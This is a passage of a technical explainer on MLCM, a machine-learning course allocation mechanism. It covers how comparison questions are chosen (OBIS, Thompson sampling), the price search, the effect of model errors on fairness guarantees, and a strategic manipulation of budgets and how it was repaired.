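An ordinary MVNN gives a single prediction for each schedule, with no indication of how reliable it is. In 2025, Soumalias and colleagues introduced the epistemic MVNN, which consists of ten MVNNs that start training from different random weights. Its prediction is the average of the ten, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

average = (u₁ + … + u₁₀) / 10,

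uncertainty = √[((u₁ − average)² + … + (u₁₀ − average)²) / 10].

Suppose five of the networks predict a value of 290 for a schedule and the other five predict 330. The average is 310 and the uncertainty is 20. For another schedule, five predict 305 and five predict 315, so the average is again 310 but the uncertainty is only 5. The student's answers have left more uncertainty about the value of the first schedule, so a question about it is more promising.

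The average keeps the useful properties of an MVNN. An extra course can't lower the average because it never lowers any of the ten predictions, and the average for the empty schedule is zero because all ten predictions are zero. This design requires ten times as much training. Soumalias and colleagues developed it for a version of MLCM in which a language model answers the comparisons. The language model makes more mistakes than they expect students to make, so they also replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that tolerates wrong answers and added a weight penalty to the second stage.

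The standard deviation measures only how much the ten networks disagree. If a student enters 20 for a course she meant to score at 80, all ten networks train on the same wrong number and may agree closely on a wrong prediction. Asking her only about schedules with high uncertainty could then miss the mistake.

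## Choosing the next comparison

A student might answer ten questions, but there are more than a billion pairs of schedules to ask about. Most of those pairs aren't worth asking about, because some include schedules she can't afford, others include schedules she would never want, and for many the model already predicts her answer correctly.

MLCM needs provisional prices to leave out schedules a student can't afford, because the final prices don't exist yet. It gets them by running the price search once on models trained only on the forms, and uses them only to choose questions. A school that wanted students to start answering right after filling in the form could instead use last year's prices, with an average price for new courses. In simulations, Soumalias and colleagues found that MLCM still worked well when the provisional prices were inaccurate.

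### Two simple rules

The simplest rule is to pick two affordable schedules at random. Most affordable schedules are mediocre, so most of the questions are about schedules the student will never receive. The rule also doesn't use anything she has already said.

A second rule, which Soumalias and colleagues call naïve, fixes both faults. It asks the student to compare the best schedule she has found so far with the affordable schedule that has the highest predicted utility among those she hasn't seen. Suppose she has seen five schedules, likes A best, and is now asked to compare A with a new schedule, F. If she prefers F, she must also prefer it to the other four, so one answer settles the order of five pairs. If she prefers A, the answer settles only that pair and leaves F's rank among the other four unknown. The second outcome becomes more common as the questions go on, because the best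 schedule so far gets harder to beat.

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) studies a similar rule, ALEC, for choosing among a short list of alternatives. ALEC re-ranks the alternatives after every answer, then asks the user to compare the top one with the highest-ranked alternative it hasn't yet been compared with. Users say how many times better one alternative is than the other, and each answer contains some random error.

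A direct comparison of two alternatives is provably the best single question for measuring the gap between them. Suppose a user has compared A with B, B with C, and C with D, and each answer has an error variance of 1. The estimated gap between A and D then has a variance of 3, because it is the sum of three answers. Asking about A and D directly cuts the variance to 0.75, while asking about A and C cuts it only to 1.67. The result doesn't establish which gap a designer should measure, and ALEC is based on the assumption that the gaps between the leader and its rivals matter most. In simulations, re-ranking helped most when there were many alternatives and few questions.

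That assumption is reasonable when a person needs only the best alternative. Course allocation also requires some knowledge of how students rank their other options, because the final prices may differ from the provisional ones. If a student's favourite schedule becomes too expensive, the mechanism has to pick the next best, and under the naïve rule the order of the runners-up comes mostly from the model's predictions.

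### Sorting schedules while the student answers

MLCM's own rule is online binary insertion sort (OBIS). It keeps a list of schedules in the student's order of preference and adds one schedule at a time.

1. The program finds the affordable schedule with the highest predicted utility that isn't already on the list.
2. It asks the student to compare this schedule with the one in the middle of the list.
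3. Her answer shows which half of the list the new schedule belongs in. The program then asks about the middle of that half, and continues until only one place is left.
4. It inserts the schedule there and records the order of every pair on the list.
5. It retrains the model on the form entries and the recorded pairs, then returns to step 1.

The first question compares the two affordable schedules with the highest predicted utility, because no list exists yet. When a list or half-list has two middle schedules, the program picks the one with the higher predicted utility.

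Suppose the list already has nine schedules. The new one could go in any of ten places, and the program starts by comparing it with the fifth. If the student prefers the new schedule, she must also prefer it to the four schedules below the fifth, so only the top four remain in question. A second answer leaves at most two of these, a third leaves at most one, and a fourth determines the new schedule's place.

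With OBIS, the program starts with the schedules that the model ranks highest, as it does under the naïve rule, but it finds exactly where each new schedule ranks instead of only checking whether it is the best so far.

### How many pairs each answer settles

Suppose the list has l schedules. There are l + 1 places for a new one, and each answer can halve the number of places that remain. The program therefore needs at most ⌈log₂(l + 1)⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Once the new schedule is in place, its order relative to all l others is known. In the worst case, the average number of new pairs per question is therefore

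l / ⌈log₂(l + 1)⌉.

The table applies this formula to a list that grows from one schedule to ten.

| Schedules on the list | Most questions needed | New pairs | Pairs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Total | 25 | 45 | 1.8 |

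Twenty-five answers are always enough to sort at least ten schedules, which gives the order of all (10 × 9) / 2 = 45 pairs among them. The two simple rules guarantee the order of only one pair per answer, or 25 pairs in all.

The advantage takes a while to appear. Soumalias and colleagues emphasise results with ten questions, but ten answers guarantee only five sorted schedules, which form ten pairs. The naïve rule guarantees the same number. If every search ends as early as possible, ten answers can sort seven schedules, which form 21 pairs. A typical student will fall between these two cases.

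Counting pairs also makes OBIS look more informative than it is. A model that ranks A above B and B above C already ranks A above C, so adding that third pair to the training data gives existing facts more weight but adds no new fact about the student. The correct order of ten schedules provides about 22 bits of information, regardless of how many pairs the program generates from it.

### A four-course example

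Soumalias and colleagues' example of a student who misjudged Courses 1 and 2 on her form also shows how OBIS picks its questions. She can take at most two of four courses, and the additive model assigns one value to each course.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Value on the form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 |
| Price | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

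Her budget is 1. Courses 1 and 2 together cost 1.2, so she can't have both, but she can afford any other pair. The next table shows what each affordable pair is really worth to her and what the model predicts at each stage.

| Schedule | True value | Before any questions | After one answer | After two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 135 | 117 | 122 | 127 |
| 1 and 4 | 125 | 120 | 125 | 120 |
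| 2 and 3 | 120 | 119 | 114 | 119 |
| 2 and 4 | 110 | 122 | 117 | 112 |
| 3 and 4 | 90 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

Every number on her form is off by between 5 and 10 points, which is enough to rank her second-worst schedule first. If she answered no comparison questions, she would get Courses 2 and 4, which are worth 110 to her.

The first question compares the two bundles with the highest predictions, Courses 2 and 4 at 122 and Courses 1 and 4 at 120. She prefers Courses 1 and 4, so training raises the estimate for Course 1 to 80 and lowers the estimate for Course 2 to 72.

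The values of the other two courses stay the same because training on a comparison depends only on the difference between the two predictions, which is

(value of 1 + value of 4) − (value of 2 + value of 4) = value of 1 − value of 2.

Course 4 is in both schedules and cancels out, while Course 3 is in neither. Changing either value would not improve the fit, so training leaves both unchanged. The values of Courses 1 and 2 change by equal and opposite amounts because each affects the difference between the schedules by the same amount. The size of these changes, 5 points, depends on the training settings.

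The schedule with the highest prediction is now Courses 1 and 4, which is really worth 125.

For the second question, the best schedule not yet on the list is Courses 1 and 3, with a prediction of 122. The list has two schedules, so either could count as the middle, and the program picks the one with the higher prediction, Courses 1 and 4. She prefers 1 and 3, which moves it to the top of the list and lets the program infer, without asking, that she also prefers it to 2 and 4. Course 1 cancels out this time because it is in both schedules being compared. Training raises Course 3 from 42 to 47 and lowers Course 4 from 45 to 40.

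The model now ranks all five pairs correctly, and the student would get Courses 1 and 3. Two answers have raised the true value of her schedule from 110 to 135. Three of the four course values are still wrong, but A-CEEI uses only the order of the pairs.

**Third and fourth questions.** The next schedule is Courses 2 and 3. OBIS compares it with the schedule in the middle of the list, Courses 1 and 4, and then with Courses 2 and 4. Both answers agree with the model, and the example leaves the model's values unchanged, though training with the cross-entropy loss would change them slightly. OBIS has now sorted four schedules using four of the six possible comparisons.

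OBIS and the naïve rule first differ on the third question. The naïve rule would compare Courses 2 and 3 with the leader, Courses 1 and 3. The model predicts values of 119 and 127, so the answer is already fairly clear. OBIS instead chooses a comparison with predicted values of 119 and 120, where either answer is almost equally likely.

Soumalias and colleagues give a second example in which the student scores Courses 1 and 2 but forgets Course 3, which is worth 40 to her. Course Match would choose Course 2 alone, worth 70. MLCM estimates the values she left blank, and its choice has a true value of 110 before she answers any comparison questions. Her answers to two comparisons then correct the order of Courses 1 and 2, which raises the true value of the choice to 125.

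### Questions the model can't predict

Soumalias and colleagues tested the three rules on 300 simulated students. After 25 questions, OBIS had settled an average of 56.2 pairs, the naïve rule 31.7 and the random rule 25. The OBIS average is about as many pairs as sorting 11 schedules would settle, one schedule more than the guarantee. Random questions rarely involve the same schedule twice, so almost no other pairs can be inferred from the answers.

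With OBIS, the student's answer matched the model's prediction about 50–60% of the time. With both simple rules, the match rate rose above 90% after just five questions. Random pairs are easy to predict because the two schedules usually differ a lot in value. The naïve rule's questions become easy to predict because it soon finds a schedule close to the best, and each new schedule it compares with that one is a little worse.

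If a model can predict an answer 90% of the time, the answer carries at most 0.47 bits of information. At 60% the limit is 0.97 bits. The effect on training is similar. Soumalias and colleagues prove that the expected loss from a question is greatest when the model gives each answer a probability of one half. When one answer has probability p, the expected cross-entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

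which is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 0.33 for p = 0.9. Since a larger loss generally means a larger change to the weights, OBIS's questions change the model more. With only ten questions, this is probably a bigger advantage than the number of inferred pairs.

But a surprising answer isn't always useful. Two schedules can be hard to rank because they are almost equally good, in which case ranking them wrongly does the student little harm, or because the model's predictions for both are uncertain, even though both are bad. OBIS mostly avoids bad schedules by adding only those with high predicted values. It is more likely to ask about nearly equal schedules, which real students may also find hardest to compare. The simulated students in this test never made a mistake, but a real student's wrong answer could put a schedule in the wrong half of the list and create several false pairs at once.

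### Rules that take account of uncertainty

OBIS uses a single prediction for each schedule. Other rules for choosing questions, called acquisition rules, also account for how uncertain the predictions are. To see how they differ, suppose a student's answers so far leave four equally likely versions of her utility for four affordable schedules.

| Schedule | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average |
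|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | 330 | 290 | 290 | 310 |
| B | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| C | 150 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 125 |
| D | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 125 |

**Expected value of information.** This rule asks how much better the student's final schedule is likely to be after an answer. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, define the value of comparing A with B as

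P(A wins) × (best prediction if A wins) + P(B wins) × (best prediction if B wins) − (best prediction now).

A student who answers without error says she prefers A in versions 1 and 2, where A is worth 330, and B in the other versions, where B is worth 310. The question is therefore worth (330 + 310) / 2 − 310 = 10 points. Comparing C with D is worth nothing, because she would never choose either.

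This is the most direct way to state the aim, but repeating the calculation for every pair would be too slow for MLCM. Wu and Gardner removed part of the computation by finding an exact formula for the change in the predictions, which holds when the model is a Gaussian process and the chance of each answer follows a normal curve instead of the logistic one. When the student prefers A to B, the prediction for another schedule X rises if X's utility tends to be high when A's lead over B is large, and falls if it tends to be low. The rule did well on their benchmark problems, often better than existing rules, though they also show a case where it does badly. MLCM can't use their formula because its models aren't Gaussian processes.

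An older shortcut is to pick the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. For A and B, the better one is worth 330 in two versions and 310 in the other two, an average of 320, which no other pair matches. When answers contain no errors, this shortcut leads to a question that is also best by the full rule. Each pair's average would be easy to calculate with the ten networks of an epistemic MVNN, but the program would still have to search for the best pair.

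Calculating the value of one question takes much less computation than doing so for a billion. Soumalias and colleagues suggest that, after OBIS chooses a question, MLCM could calculate its value by training one copy of the model on each possible answer and averaging the improvements. MLCM could then show the student how much she can expect to gain by continuing. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) extends this idea with a rule for choosing between a comparison and a direct measurement of value that accounts for the resources each requires. A school could use a similar rule to choose when to ask a student for a number instead of a comparison, but it would need to know how much more effort a number takes.

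**Information maximisation**, or infomax, picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, measured by how much the predicted probability varies between versions. If the program divides the utilities by 100 before using the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the student prefers A to B is 0.55 in two versions and 0.45 in the others. For C and D it is 0.62 or 0.38, so the rule asks about C and D. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rule can waste questions on options that earlier answers have shown to be poor.

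In **double Thompson sampling**, the program picks one version at random and takes the best schedule in that version. It then keeps picking versions at random until one has a different best schedule. In the example, the best schedule is A or B in every version, so the question compares those two. The rule concentrates on schedules that might be the best, and doesn't require calculating what would happen after each answer. With an epistemic MVNN, each of the ten networks is a version.

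**Boltzmann exploration** draws two schedules at random, weighting each by e^(average prediction / temperature), where the designer sets the temperature. At a temperature of 100, A is 6.4 times as likely as C to be drawn first, and about two questions in three compare A with B. The rule favours schedules with high predictions but ignores how uncertain those predictions are.

### Testing four rules

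Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the last three rules in a different setting, where a program learns which of a language model's replies people prefer. For each prompt, the program chose two of 100 candidate replies, and a larger model simulated the human judge. Double Thompson sampling reached high performance with far fewer questions than the alternatives.

In 2025, Soumalias and colleagues tried the same rules in the course allocation simulator. They assigned a value of 100 to the schedule each student would get from her form alone.

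| Rule | Average value | 95% confidence interval | Runs in which the student gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 119.3 | 112.8 to 125.8 | 74% |
| Boltzmann exploration | 111.0 | 102.1 to 119.8 | 60% |
| Information maximisation | 110.5 | 102.5 to 118.6 | 66% |
| Random pairs | 109.9 | 100.9 to 118.9 | 64% |

Double Thompson sampling gained 19.3%, compared with 10–11% for the other rules. Soumalias and colleagues say this doubles the improvement, which is true of the averages, but the confidence intervals overlap. Its lead over Boltzmann exploration is 8.4 points, with a margin of error of about 11 if the runs for the different rules were independent. Comparing the rules on the same simulated students might give a clearer result, but the published tests compare each rule only with the form.

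The comparison also favoured the winner, double Thompson sampling. Soumalias and colleagues searched for the best combination of training settings and acquisition rule, and the combination that won used double Thompson sampling. They then tested the other three rules with the same training settings, without retuning them for each rule.

None of this shows which rule would work best with students. A language model answered the questions from a written description of each student's preferences, and about 28% of its answers were wrong. It could answer hundreds of questions, far more than a student would. Every course also had unlimited seats, so the program only had to find the student's best schedule overall, which double Thompson sampling does well.

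OBIS was not among the four rules. In the same simulation, MLCM gained 14.2% with 20 OBIS questions that students answered themselves, but that figure can't be compared directly with 19.3% because the number and accuracy of the answers were so different. A fair test would give OBIS and double Thompson sampling the same number of answers, ten or 20, from the same students at realistic prices. Soumalias and colleagues suggested uncertainty-based rules for future work when they introduced OBIS.

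### When the best-looking question is a bad one

Even the expected value of information looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that may bring little immediate benefit but make the next one much more useful. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, shows how much this can matter for questions about prices.

In its simplest example, two bidders want the same item. The auctioneer doesn't know their values but knows that there are three possibilities.

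| Bidders' values | Probability | Prices that clear the market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.35 | 3 to 4 |
| 6 and 5 | 0.40 | 5 to 6 |

In each round the auctioneer names a price and sees who wants the item. The auction ends when the price clears the market, and the aim is to finish in as few rounds as possible.

A greedy auctioneer starts with the price most likely to work, which is 5. If it fails, neither bidder wants the item, and this would happen with either of the lower pairs of values. The failure therefore gives no help in choosing between them. The auctioneer tries 3 next and then 1, so the expected number of rounds is

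(0.40 × 1) + (0.35 × 2) + (0.25 × 3) = 1.85.

Now suppose the auctioneer starts at 3.5. The chance of immediate success is slightly lower, at 35%. But if the price fails, the response shows why. If both bidders want the item, their values are 6 and 5, and if neither does, they are 2 and 1. The second price always works, so the expected number of rounds is

(0.35 × 1) + (0.65 × 2) = 1.65.

FastCombo, the system introduced in the paper, learned this opening by training on complete auctions, with a penalty for every round. All five versions trained on the example started with a price between 3.43 and 3.63.

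The gap can grow without limit as the number of possibilities increases. The paper constructs a similar auction with K possible pairs of values, in which each failed greedy price rules out only one pair. The greedy auctioneer needs (K + 2) / 3 rounds on average, while an auctioneer who always tests the middle possibility needs at most ⌈log₂(K + 1)⌉. For K = 100, that is 34 rounds versus 7, and for K = 1,000, it is 334 versus 10.

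This worst case was built to make a greedy rule fail. In the paper's more realistic auctions, however, a Bayesian rule that looks only one step ahead needed fewer rounds than FastCombo in three of four test domains (3.45 against 6.59 in one of them). FastCombo's clear advantage was in computing time, as the Bayesian rule took roughly 300 to 900 times as long to choose its prices. Even in the example with three possibilities, the Bayesian rule matches FastCombo's 1.65 rounds if its settings give more credit to prices that nearly clear the market.

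The theorem doesn't apply to comparison questions. A price goes to all the bidders at once and can produce several different responses, while a comparison goes to one student and has two possible answers. A price can also end the auction by clearing the market, but no single comparison can show that MLCM has found a student's best schedule. The auctioneer in the theorem knows the probability of every possible set of values and the one bundle each bidder wants, whereas MLCM has to learn which bundles a student wants.

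The reason for testing the middle does carry over. The naïve rule resembles the greedy auctioneer because it keeps asking whether the newest schedule is the best one, and the answer is usually "no," which provides little other information. OBIS asks about the middle of the list, so either answer provides a similar amount of information. Each answer halves the number of places the schedule could occupy, but some distinctions between places don't matter. Whether a schedule is eighth or ninth makes no difference to a student who will receive one of her top three.

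## Turning the learned models into an allocation

Once students stop answering comparisons, MLCM uses the learned models to give everyone a schedule. This is the last of its five phases.

| Phase | What the student does | What the university does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form | Enters values and adjustments, then decides whether to use the learning feature | Collects the forms |
| 2. Initial model | Nothing | Trains a model on each participant's form |
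| 3. Provisional prices | Nothing | Searches for prices, using models for participants and form totals for everyone else |
| 4. Comparisons | Answers as many questions as she likes, in her own time | Retrains her model and chooses the next question |
| 5. Final allocation | Receives a schedule | Searches for prices again with the updated models, then deals with overfull courses and empty seats |

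### Why the questions need prices

Suppose a student has 5,000 tokens, and her ten favourite schedules all include the same two courses, which cost 3,000 tokens each. She can't afford any of these schedules, but without prices, OBIS might ask her 25 questions to rank them. Her answers would help only if the model learned from them about cheaper schedules. Provisional prices exclude the ten schedules from the start.

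However, the university can't calculate these prices until every form is in, so students have to wait to answer questions. Using last year's prices instead would remove the wait and one of the two price searches. Soumalias and colleagues warn that the questions would be less useful if demand had changed a lot, or if a new course, which would start at an average price, proved very popular or unpopular.

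They tested inaccurate prices by replacing each provisional price with a random one between zero and twice its value. MLCM still raised average utility by 9.2% over Course Match, compared with 10.5% when the prices were accurate. But these errors were independent, so some would cancel out within a schedule. With last year's prices, a new course with a famous teacher would look affordable to every student, and many would answer questions about schedules they couldn't get. Last year's prices are therefore best suited to a school whose courses and demand change little.

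### Prices, overfull courses and empty seats

The final computation has the same three stages as Course Match.

**Finding prices.** In the original version, which Budish and colleagues describe in their paper on Course Match, the computer starts with random prices, works out which schedule each student would buy, and compares demand with capacity. It then tries about 50 similar sets of prices. Some change every price in proportion to the course's excess demand, and others change only one or a few prices. The computer moves to the set with the smallest clearing error, skipping any that would repeat an earlier allocation. After five steps without improvement, it starts again from new random prices.

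Each set of prices requires a separate calculation for every student. For Wharton, that comes to about

1,700 students × 50 sets of prices × 100 steps × 500 starts = 4.25 billion calculations.

At a thousandth of a second each, they would take seven weeks on a single processor, so Wharton divided the work among many.

**Removing oversubscription.** If some courses are still overfull, the computer repeatedly raises the price of the most overfull one until every course is within its limit. This limit can be higher than the school's target. For example, the school might want 36 students in a course whose room has 40 seats. The price search then uses the target of 36, while this stage enforces the limit of 40.

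**Refilling empty seats.** Higher prices tend to leave empty seats in courses that students want. To fill them, the computer raises every budget by the same percentage and lets students take turns buying the remaining seats. This fills more seats, but a student with an early turn may get an excellent course that others wanted just as much.

### A faster price search

In 2023, Budish and colleagues published a much faster way to find prices, which MLCM also uses. The basic version has four steps.

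1. Set every price to zero.
2. Find the small changes to students' budgets that bring demand closest to capacity at these prices.
3. If the clearing error is zero, stop.
4. Otherwise, raise the prices of overfull courses and lower those of underfilled ones, in proportion to the error, and return to step 2.

Changing budgets allows finer corrections than changing prices. Suppose 41 students want a course with 40 seats, and two of them are spending their last token. Raising the price by one token would exclude both and leave a seat empty. Taking a token from one of those two students would exclude only her. In the tests, the initial budgets ranged from 1.01 to 1.03 units, and the algorithm could change each by up to 0.01.

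Budish and colleagues also stopped adjusting course prices individually. Individual adjustments had done better in earlier tests on simulated data, but on real data it was faster to change all the prices together, even when a step temporarily increased the error.

In one test, the full version of the new algorithm eliminated the clearing error in less than a minute, while the old one hadn't after four hours. The largest real problems took under an hour on a laptop. No theorem guarantees that prices with zero error exist, but the algorithm has found them on real problems so far. When it does, the other two stages are unnecessary.

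### How model errors weaken the guarantees

A-CEEI's efficiency and fairness guarantees assume that the mechanism has access to students' true preferences. Soumalias and colleagues prove weaker versions for learned models. If every model's prediction for every schedule is within ε of the student's true utility, the allocation from the price search has the following properties.

- **Best affordable schedule.** Each student's schedule is worth at most 2ε less to her than the best one she could afford.
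- **Envy.** If a student envies a classmate, removing some single course from the classmate's schedule reduces her envy to at most 2ε. For five-course schedules, this holds as long as budgets differ by no more than 25%.
- **Maximin share.** Each student falls at most 2ε short of her maximin share, calculated as if the class had one more student.
- **Efficiency.** If the prices clear the market exactly, no other allocation would make every student better off by more than 2ε.

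The factor of two appears because the model can be wrong about both schedules in a comparison. If ε is 10, the model might undervalue the student's best affordable schedule by almost 10 points and overvalue another by almost 10. She could then receive a schedule worth almost 20 points less.

These guarantees can still allow large losses. ε must be at least as large as the worst prediction error for any schedule, and Soumalias and colleagues don't estimate it for their simulated students. If the worst error were 50 points, a student whose best affordable schedule was worth 300 could receive one worth 200. The efficiency guarantee rules out an allocation only if another would be better for every student, so it allows one even when another would be much better for 99 students and no worse for the hundredth.

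The maximin guarantee also requires budgets to differ by less than 1/n, where n is the number of students. The simulations of MLCM had 100 students, which makes the limit 1%, but they let budgets differ by 4%, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The proofs also don't cover the two later stages, which matter whenever the price search leaves some error.

### The case for truthful answers

A-CEEI is strategyproof in the large. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) restates Azevedo and Budish's formal definition of this property. In its basic form, the definition treats other students' reports as independent random draws from a distribution in which every report is possible. It requires that, for any margin, however small, no lie raises a student's expected utility by more than that margin once there are enough students.

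The definition concerns a student who doesn't know exactly what her classmates will report. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* describes a stricter standard, under which reporting truthfully must be nearly optimal whatever the others report. It also notes that both standards assume people will settle for a strategy that is only nearly optimal.

In Course Match, as in A-CEEI, when there are many students, each one does best by reporting her preferences truthfully because she is a price-taker, meaning she has to treat prices as given. The refilling stage could weaken this incentive, but the limit on clearing error doesn't grow with the number of students, so the chance that refilling affects any one student approaches zero as that number grows. Soumalias and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to MLCM, though parts of it lack a proof.

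| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A-CEEI is strategyproof in the large when students report complete rankings | Proved |
| The two later stages of Course Match preserve this property | Argued, but Budish and colleagues wrote in 2023 that refilling is not known to have it |
| Replacing form totals with learned models preserves this property | Argued |
| At fixed prices, truthful answers get a student within 2ε of her best affordable schedule | Proved if truthful answers produce a model with errors below ε |

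A-CEEI's guarantee against gains from lying applies only when there are many more students than possible rankings of schedules, and even with 25 courses there are about 2^757,000 rankings. The forms students fill out allow fewer distinct reports, but still far more than any school has students. The proof is therefore little help in judging whether students at a real school could gain by lying, which has to be tested by experiment.

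### Small classes

The argument is weakest for a small programme. In a class of 16, one student takes a fifth of the seats in a five-seat course, so her report can easily change the course's price.

Refilling may also affect a larger share of students when the group is small. With 25 courses and five per student, the theoretical limit on clearing error allows an error of up to 37 seats, such as two in each of 12 courses and one in each of the other 13. That is nearly half of the 80 seats wanted by 16 students, but less than 1% of the 4,000 wanted by 800. The new price search reduces this concern as long as it keeps finding prices with zero error.

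*Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) proposes a different kind of mechanism, which takes an efficient, envy-free allocation for an idealised economy with a very large population and adapts it to real groups with a similar mix of preferences and a similar supply per person. The mechanism has an approximate incentive guarantee for such groups, but the designer has to specify the idealised economy first.

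### Could a false comparison help?

MLCM raises another problem, which has nothing to do with prices. A truthful answer can improve one of the model's predictions and worsen another.

Suppose a student values four courses at 50, 70, 64 and 80 and can take two. Courses 2 and 3 clash. Courses 3 and 4 are worth an extra 20 together, but she forgot to enter this on the form. An additive model like the one in the earlier example changes the values of the courses involved by 5 points when an answer contradicts it.

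| Schedule | True value | Prediction before the question | Prediction after a truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 164 | 144 | 149 |
| 2 and 4 | 150 | 150 | 145 |
| 1 and 4 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 and 2 | 120 | 120 | 115 |
| 1 and 3 | 114 | 114 | 119 |

At the provisional prices she can afford all five schedules, so OBIS asks her to choose between the top two, which are Courses 2 and 4 and Courses 3 and 4. She truthfully chooses Courses 3 and 4. The model can't represent the bonus, so it raises its value for Course 3 and lowers its value for Course 2. If she can still afford Course 4 at the final prices, she gets the schedule worth 164. If Course 4 has become too expensive, she gets Courses 1 and 3, worth 114, although she would prefer Courses 1 and 2.

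If she had lied, the model would have kept its original values. She would have got 6 points more if Course 4 was too expensive and 14 points less if it wasn't. Lying would therefore benefit her only if she thought she had more than a 70% chance of not being able to afford Course 4.

An MVNN might learn the bonus, and further truthful answers might correct the mistake. But the example shows that a student can gain by lying even when she can't affect prices, so a larger class doesn't remove the gain. If truthful answers produce a model with errors below ε, lying can gain her at most 2ε at fixed prices, because telling the truth already gets her a schedule within 2ε of the best one she can afford.

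To benefit from such a lie, a student would need to predict both the final prices and how training would change her model. Answering truthfully is probably the best practical advice, but nobody has proved that it is always best. Course Match has a similar weakness when a student's preferences don't fit its form, since entering inaccurate numbers might then get her a better schedule.

### A manipulation and its repair

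The faster price search let Budish and colleagues look for profitable lies directly. Their program started with a student's real report, which they treated as truthful, and tried raising or lowering the score of one course at a time. It kept the change that helped most and repeated the process. They then retested each promising lie up to 200 times with new random budgets.

At two of three schools, the program found at most one student who could gain by lying about their preferences under any version of A-CEEI. The third, an Ivy League business school with about 500 students, had a problem caused by the way the algorithm adjusts budgets. Budish and colleagues hadn't predicted this problem in over a year of work on the algorithm.

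Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a computing course. Alice also wants to do independent research, which is free and has unlimited places, and she values it more than the computing course. Bob's second choice is a cheap economics course that is already full. If Bob doesn't get the computing course, he will buy the economics course and put it over capacity. The algorithm avoids this by giving Bob a larger budget than Alice, so he gets the computing seat and she gets only research.

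The algorithm already had a rule to prevent unfair budget changes. It ranked students by their initial random budgets and did not allow anyone to envy a lower-ranked student. But the rule doesn't protect Alice, even if she ranks higher than Bob, because she prefers research to his computing course and so doesn't envy him.

Alice can get around this by scoring research below the computing course. She would then envy Bob whenever he got the seat, so the algorithm can't favour him if she ranks higher. She also keeps her research place because it is free. She doesn't need to know anything about Bob, and in this example the lie never hurts her.

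Budish and colleagues fixed the problem by including free courses in the envy check. Each student must like her own schedule at least as much as any schedule made from a lower-ranked student's courses and free courses. If Alice ranks above Bob, she no longer needs to lie to protect herself. She would prefer Bob's computing course plus research to research alone, so the rule excludes any allocation that gives her only research while Bob gets computing.

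The table shows how many students at the third school could gain by lying, and their average gain. The Harvard draft, in which students take turns choosing courses, was already known to reward lying and served as a comparison.

| Mechanism | Students who gain, knowing classmates' reports | Average gain | Students who gain, not knowing them | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-CEEI without an envy rule | 21 | 13.5% | 20 | 7.4% |
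| A-CEEI with the original rule | 15 | 8.5% | 11 | 4.7% |
| A-CEEI with free courses included | 1 | 0.02% | 0 | – |
| Harvard draft | 107 | 23.5% | 117 | 20.7% |

The repair worked well against the lies the program could find, but students might invent more complicated ones.

Budish and colleagues found this manipulation in the first version of their new algorithm, though Soumalias and colleagues attribute it to the original Course Match. The original was too slow to test, and Budish and colleagues only speculate that students could manipulate it in a related way.

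It is also unclear whether MLCM has the repair. Soumalias and colleagues say they added the new rule, but the formula in their appendix is the original one, without free courses. If their program follows that formula, Alice could use the same trick in MLCM by changing her form. They don't report searching for profitable lies in MLCM, so it would be worth checking whether the trick works before a school adopts the mechanism.

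### Other ways to use the models

Because each student has a separate model, her answers can affect her classmates only through prices and the allocation of seats, as in Course Match. If students shared a model, one student's answers could also change the preferences it predicts for others.

Soumalias and colleagues also considered using the models to suggest corrections to the form. Each student would accept or reject the suggestions, and Course Match would use the revised form, so she would see and approve the numbers that determine her schedule. But after filling in the form and answering comparisons, she would have to review corrections to her entries for perhaps dozens of courses. She might make new mistakes, and the form still couldn't express everything she wanted. Allocating by the model avoids this work, but the student has to trust predictions she hasn't checked. Soumalias and colleagues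 suggest that future versions could explain what the model has inferred from her answers.

The learning feature is optional. A student can opt out from the start, or try the questions and then go back to her form entries. To help her decide, a school could ask her one more comparison question, between the best schedule at the provisional prices according to her form entries and the best according to the learned model.

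A school that wants to keep its Course Match software could use **MLCM-Projected**, which converts each learned model back into a completed Course Match form. The program generates 1,000 random schedules, gets the model's prediction for each, and finds the base values and pair adjustments within the original form's limits that best reproduce those predictions. Course Match then computes the allocation from the completed forms.

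The conversion loses anything the form can't express. The choice of random schedules is also odd, because a student can take at most five courses. Each course has a 50% chance of being included, so with 25 courses the average schedule has 12 or 13, and only about two of the 1,000 would have five or fewer. Even so, MLCM-Projected matched MLCM's average utility in simulations, though computing the allocation took roughly ten times as long.

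## Measured gains for students in simulation

Measuring how much MLCM helps requires knowing how much each student really likes her schedule, and schools don't have that information. Soumalias and colleagues therefore built a simulator that generates students with complete preferences, fills in a form with mistakes for each one, and compares the true value of the schedules that different mechanisms would give them.

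### Inventing students

The simulator first marks either six or nine of the 25 courses as popular. Each student gets a random selection of the popular courses as her favourites. The simulator then draws her value for every course at random, from a higher range for her favourites than for the rest. With only six popular courses, more students share the same favourites and compete for the same seats.

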